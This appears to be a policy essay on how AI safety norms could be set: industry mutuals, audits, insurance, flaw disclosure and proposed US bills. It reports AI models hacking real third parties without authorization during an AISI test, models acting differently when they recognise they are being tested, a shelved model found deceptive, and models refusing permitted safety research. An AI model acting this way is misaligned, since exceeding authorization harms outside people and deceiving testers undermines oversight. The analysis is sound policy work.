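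The idea has good precedents outside nuclear power and the New England mills. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Shipowners have insured one another's liabilities for about 170 years, and their clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Many of the largest American law firms also belong to mutuals, although they compete for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

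But five AI developers can't spread the cost of a catastrophe nearly as widely as shipowners can spread the cost of a wreck across thousands of ships. The developers' valuations suggest they could raise a great deal of money, but their shares might collapse after a disaster, just when victims needed to be paid. A mutual of AI developers would therefore be more useful for making its members watch one another than for guaranteeing compensation.

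Getting AI companies to join a shared insurer would also be difficult. The safest developers might not want to pay for the riskiest, and a company that thinks its models are unlikely to cause a disaster will see little point in insuring against one. Trout concludes that insurance could do much good in the AI industry but would need help from policy. One option he suggests is to require companies to insure against catastrophes and bar each from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

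The proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would use the law to get a similar effect, by making all frontier developers share liability for certain disasters. That would leave more money for victims and give the companies a reason to monitor one another, perhaps through a mutual insurer. But this may not be enough, because a small shared liability did not get American nuclear operators to inspect one another before Three Mile Island. The developers' shared liability would have to be large, and they would need a right to inspect one another.

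### Whose interests would it serve?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions must serve the public interest. Companies that police one another would still tend to refuse expensive precautions that mainly protect the public. A mutual would reduce this problem only if the law made its members pay for the harm they caused.

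Supporters of self-regulation can reply that no federal regulator was available in the fall of 2026. Londono calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Voluntary standards can later become law, as the electricity industry's did, though only after decades and a second enormous blackout. But a voluntary body can also give politicians an excuse to do nothing. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

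Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are open to a body like FINRA but worry about who would pay for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which undermined trust in the ratings. Even FINRA's public majority may drift toward the industry's point of view. They would therefore keep industry money out of decisions about what counts as safe, and have AI companies pay for shared testing tools instead. That division is sensible, but it would stop the companies' own body from writing safety norms. UL's history suggests that industry money is less harmful when companies can't take their business to a more lenient competitor.

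Developers currently decide, one release at a time, whether outsiders may examine a model and under what confidentiality terms. One advantage of self-policing is that a shared body could make access a condition of membership. It would then hold sensitive information from every member, which the Council on Foreign Relations article warns would make it a prime target for spies. It would also have to decide how to use that access, since there is no settled science of testing frontier models. INPO's inspectors often relied on judgment when the evidence was incomplete, and experienced AI researchers could do the same, but companies could dispute a judgment more easily than a measurement.

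### Competitors, inside and outside

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Agreeing on a common method of testing models is unlikely to cause much legal trouble, but an agreement to delay releases or slow research could look like a plan to restrict competition. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work.

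Government supervision can reduce the antitrust risk. Courts have sometimes held that antitrust law must give way where the SEC actively regulates the conduct. A standards body without government oversight could not make that argument, so the companies could end up with rules that are legally safe because they require very little. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and it would have good reason to demand public supervision in return.

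Established companies might also write rules that suit themselves. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court later refused to exempt this tactic from antitrust law. Some people in AI have a similar fear about the Standards Authority, which would decide which models are capable enough to need evaluation. Thresholds based on dangerous abilities would spare most small companies from evaluation, but the thresholds would be more credible if people outside the largest developers set them.

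The companies that stay out may matter even more. Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Chinese developers have no obvious reason to join a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic created. INPO covered every American nuclear operator, and few of its members had to worry about losing customers to foreign reactors. Customers can easily use AI models from other countries, so members of the AI body could lose business to companies that skipped the precautions.

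Requiring evaluation before a model can be sold in the United States, as Hassabis suggested, would cover foreign companies that want American customers, but it would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The leading companies still have reason to act when coverage is incomplete, since their own models are among the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. But incomplete coverage limits how burdensome a voluntary precaution can become before members start to leave.

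### Does one company's restraint move the others?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision is a possible test of whether restraint spreads by example. If it does, rivals should have become more willing to hold back their own models.

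There is little sign so far that other companies followed OpenAI's example of shelving a model. Google's Gemini 4 was available by late October, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Gemini 4's release doesn't prove that the example failed, since Google may have tested the model more carefully because of OpenAI's decision, or found nothing wrong with it. OpenAI may also have given up less than it appears. The Wall Street Journal reported that the shelved model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, which would have bothered customers too.

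That month, Amodei called for developers to slow down, and on September 23 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would. Altman may have been responding to Amodei, but both were also responding to the same hacking incidents and public alarm. There would be better evidence that one company's restraint influences another if a company delayed a model because a competitor had shelved one with similar test results. Such a delay would be easier to arrange if the companies agreed in advance which results rule out a release, which the accord does not ask them to do.

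## Could outsiders set safety norms for AI companies?

Outsiders could set norms for AI companies without waiting for the companies to agree with each other. In other industries, outsiders who succeeded had some advantage. IIHS could buy and crash any car it wanted, boiler insurers had to pay for explosions, security researchers could publish a flaw without anyone's permission, and NHTSA could bind every carmaker at once. People outside the AI companies have each of these advantages only in part.

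### Testing a model that nobody can buy

Anyone with an account can put dangerous requests to a released model and publish the answers, much as IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and crash it. A carmaker can't take that car back, whereas an AI company can see what a tester is doing, close the account, or change the model the day after the results come out. Open-weight models are closer to cars in this respect because a tester can keep a copy.

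AI companies use unreleased models internally. Outsiders cannot buy these models, so they need the developer's permission to examine them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outside testing worked at the end of 2025. Most testers had the same access as ordinary customers. A few saw models early, and some government institutes could also read a model's written reasoning or internal company documents. Access to a model's inner workings was very rare. Companies set the terms in confidential contracts and could influence what testers examined, when they did it and what they published. Testers who wanted access to future models also had a reason to soften their criticism. Some companies did not name the testers they had used.

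In a recent example, Anthropic gave the testing organization METR eight weeks of access to investigate after Claude models entered other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic and METR can extend the access by mutual agreement. Eight weeks may be plenty for four incidents, but Anthropic could refuse an extension just when METR most wanted one. The owner of a nuclear plant, by contrast, can't make an NRC inspector leave. METR's help is valuable because Anthropic had relied on one of its own models, Claude, to look for further misconduct by its models. That review covered 9.2 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

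Voluntary access has still done some good. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. These institutes are an exception to the claim in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that companies' safety claims still rely entirely on their own evaluations or on vendors they select. But the institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they judge.

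### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

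The paper defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Suppose a company says it tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff may use it. At a low level, an auditor might read the company's test reports. At a higher level, the auditor might also interview staff and search computing records for untested models. At the highest level, the auditor must be able to rule out any significant deception, such as forged records.

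Level 1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits to reach Level 1. The paper suggests Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now a determined company could probably deceive its auditors.

Auditors would need to see confidential material about training, computing power and management decisions. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive documents on company premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. Expiry matters more for AI than for cars, because a company can alter a model every week, while a car's structure stays the same after it leaves the factory.

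The main problem with private auditors, according to the paper, is that their clients pay them. Enron's auditor approved its accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. The paper therefore recommends standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and a body that has government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It argues for private auditors over government ones because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight.

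Many contributors work for organizations that might win business under this plan, including METR, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so their claims about demand for audits deserve close scrutiny. But the case for better access does not depend on who sells the audits, and the contributors are frank about how far current practice falls short. The six companies in the White House accord will have to hire their auditors before most of this system exists.

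### Why there is no crash test for AI

Even an auditor with full access would need a way to decide whether a model was safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

IIHS can interpret the force on a dummy's chest because researchers know roughly how much force a person can survive. It can also compare its ratings with deaths on the road. Nobody has comparable evidence linking an AI model's test scores to real harm, and the worst harms people fear have not happened, so there are no accidents to compare the scores with.

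Unlike cars, AI models can also often detect that they are being tested, and might behave better when they do. This matters more for tests of what a model will choose to do than for tests of what it can do, such as whether it can break into a computer. UK AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and describes the question of what a model will choose to do as "a significantly harder scientific problem".

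AISI placed Anthropic models, including one that Anthropic had not yet released, in simulated situations where they could sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. An open refusal is more honest than sabotage, but it could also slow the research, and there is no agreed rule for how a rating should count it.

Testers can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe, because dangerous behavior may be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 122 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance. A popular model may do a million tasks in a day, so its customers would see the behavior about 100 times a day.

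Testing can still be useful. UL began testing products before it had good data, and its engineers sometimes guessed. An outsider could start with crude tests for AI and improve them, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

### A finding that Anthropic had to answer

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It reported in August that a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in ten of those runs. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involved a model from OpenAI.

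AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off their safeguards against hacking. It had not told them to stay offline and was at first unsure whether they understood that their targets were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The incident might therefore reflect a misunderstanding rather than bad behavior.

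AISI investigated this by replaying the scenario with changes. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance alone does not explain its behavior.

Anthropic first called for a broader conversation about how to test AI agents safely. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said an in-depth analysis was under way. In October, Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

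AISI thus produced evidence about a leading model, Mythos 5, without having trained it. Anthropic took the evidence seriously and answered it in public, but AISI had no power to punish the company, and it is unclear whether the finding drove away any customers, as a poor crash rating can. The result is also hard to turn into a rating, because AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at recognizing tests, or both.

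AISI's own precautions failed too. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then its test had reached people who had not agreed to take part. IIHS can crash a car without endangering anyone outside the building, but a hacking agent can reach people outside the test, so outsiders who test such agents need safety norms of their own.

### Will insurers inspect AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up whose founders proposed a mutual insurer for frontier developers, also has a plan for commercial insurance. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering customers or editing code. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A business can have its agent tested against AIUC-1 and, if it passes, use the certificate to seek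 insurance.

This resembles the early UL, but AIUC-1 mainly concerns products that businesses build on AI models. It could give a shop a reason to stop its AI customer-service agent from leaking addresses, but it does little to govern how a frontier developer trains or tests a new model. It may still influence developers indirectly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, citing AIUC's standard as an example. If enough customers wanted those terms, developers would have a reason to accept audits.

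In late 2025 several other large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. But insurers can exclude a risk from ordinary policies and then charge extra to cover it, so these requests are not neutral evidence that AI is uninsurable. Exclusions also create demand for specialists such as AIUC.

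Insurers have good reason to fear losses that happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a total loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only risk is a 1 percent chance each year that a flaw in it causes all of them a total loss at once. The average yearly cost is still $100 million, but in a year when that happens, the insurer owes $10 billion. It would have to hold far more money in reserve or refuse most of the customers.

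The worst AI disasters people worry about could cost much more than that. Insurers have stopped covering catastrophic risks before. Many dropped terrorism coverage after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses so that they would offer it again.

An insurer could cap its payout, but that would weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion for an accident that would do $500 billion of damage, and a precaution cuts the chance of the accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The precaution is worth $500 million to society but only $1 million to the insurer. The insurer might therefore demand cheap precautions and ignore expensive ones that would be well worth their cost to society.

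Daniel Schwarcz, the law professor who doubted insurers' power as regulators, extended his doubts to AI in 2025 with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. Their evidence came from cyber insurance, which supporters had also expected to make companies safer. Cyber insurers struggled to learn which precautions prevented attacks, partly because attackers kept changing their methods, and they had limited success in improving their customers' security. Schwarcz and Wolff argued that AI insurers would face the same problem with even less experience to draw on.

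This is a strong argument against relying on insurers now, but a weaker argument that they will never be useful. When ransomware caused heavy losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to log in with more than a password. They knew this precaution was cheap and effective, and they had recently paid claims from customers who lacked it. AI insurers might also require precautions against frequent, modest losses, such as those caused when an agent deletes a customer's files. They are much less likely to learn how to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe before it happens.

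### Who may report a flaw?

Reporting flaws takes less money and fewer permissions than any other way for outsiders to set safety norms. In 2023 researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, sometimes began to reproduce its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI privately and published 90 days later, as a researcher might with a flaw in an operating system.

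Researchers who do such reporting have limited protection. A researcher who gets a model to produce dangerous answers may be breaking the company's terms of use and can lose their account. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. The policy was also written for computer security, so it may not cover research on other problems, such as a model that encourages self-harm. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to give AI safety researchers an exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks.

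*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to punish researchers who followed the rules. A coordination center would pass reports to everyone affected. The center matters because one trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

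AI developers have adopted parts of this approach. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole range of dangerous questions. But they chose who could take part, and OpenAI required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Software companies responded to outside researchers in the 1990s because those researchers could publish what they found. A bounty of this kind buys useful help without giving researchers that power. Brundage and colleagues were still asking developers and policymakers for safe harbors in January 2026.

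There is a good argument for some of this caution. A software company can usually patch a bug, after which publishing it does limited harm. An AI developer may block one version of a jailbreak while many variants keep working, so a published method for extracting advice on biological weapons could still help someone build such a weapon. Researchers could report publicly that a safeguard failed and show the method only to developers and governments. That would keep some pressure on the company, though less than a working demonstration that anyone could check.

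### What Congress might let outsiders do

A law could give outsiders the right of access they lack and bind companies that would never volunteer. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require outside audits. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the law fully covers information security, partly covers misuse and unintended behavior, and leaves out social harms such as emotional dependence. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

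Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared their main differences:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
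| Who would test models? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| What would a model have to pass? | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Outsiders can't buy an unreleased model, but under this bill evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also strengthen the case for insurance by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

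The outline's sponsors present it as an alternative to self-policing. "No industry gets to police itself", Rep. Sara Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This is historically wrong, since nuclear operators have inspected one another for decades, but they did so under a regulator's oversight.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. He had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill relies on private verifiers, whose independence would depend on who chose and paid them. In aviation, Boeing paid the salaries of its employees who acted for the FAA.

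The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has changed since Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July. According to BillTrack50, the July version would have required the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden many state laws on AI risk. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep going further than Congress.

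NHTSA's history suggests that safety standards for AI would be harder to defend than an order to stop one model after a specific incident. Courts often struck down standards that required equipment few cars had, and AI companies could similarly object to a standard based on a test that nobody had validated. Recalls were easier to defend, but an order to stop a model, like a recall, would usually come after something had gone wrong.

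A government evaluator also needs independence from politicians. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. This may be ordinary coordination, but if the center could block a model worth billions of dollars, politicians would be tempted to use it to reward or punish companies. People would also have little trust in its findings if they suspected that the White House had influenced them.

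The proposals are also slow compared with AI development. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after it passed. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again in the next Congress. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that month, most of its rules would not apply until the summer of 2028.
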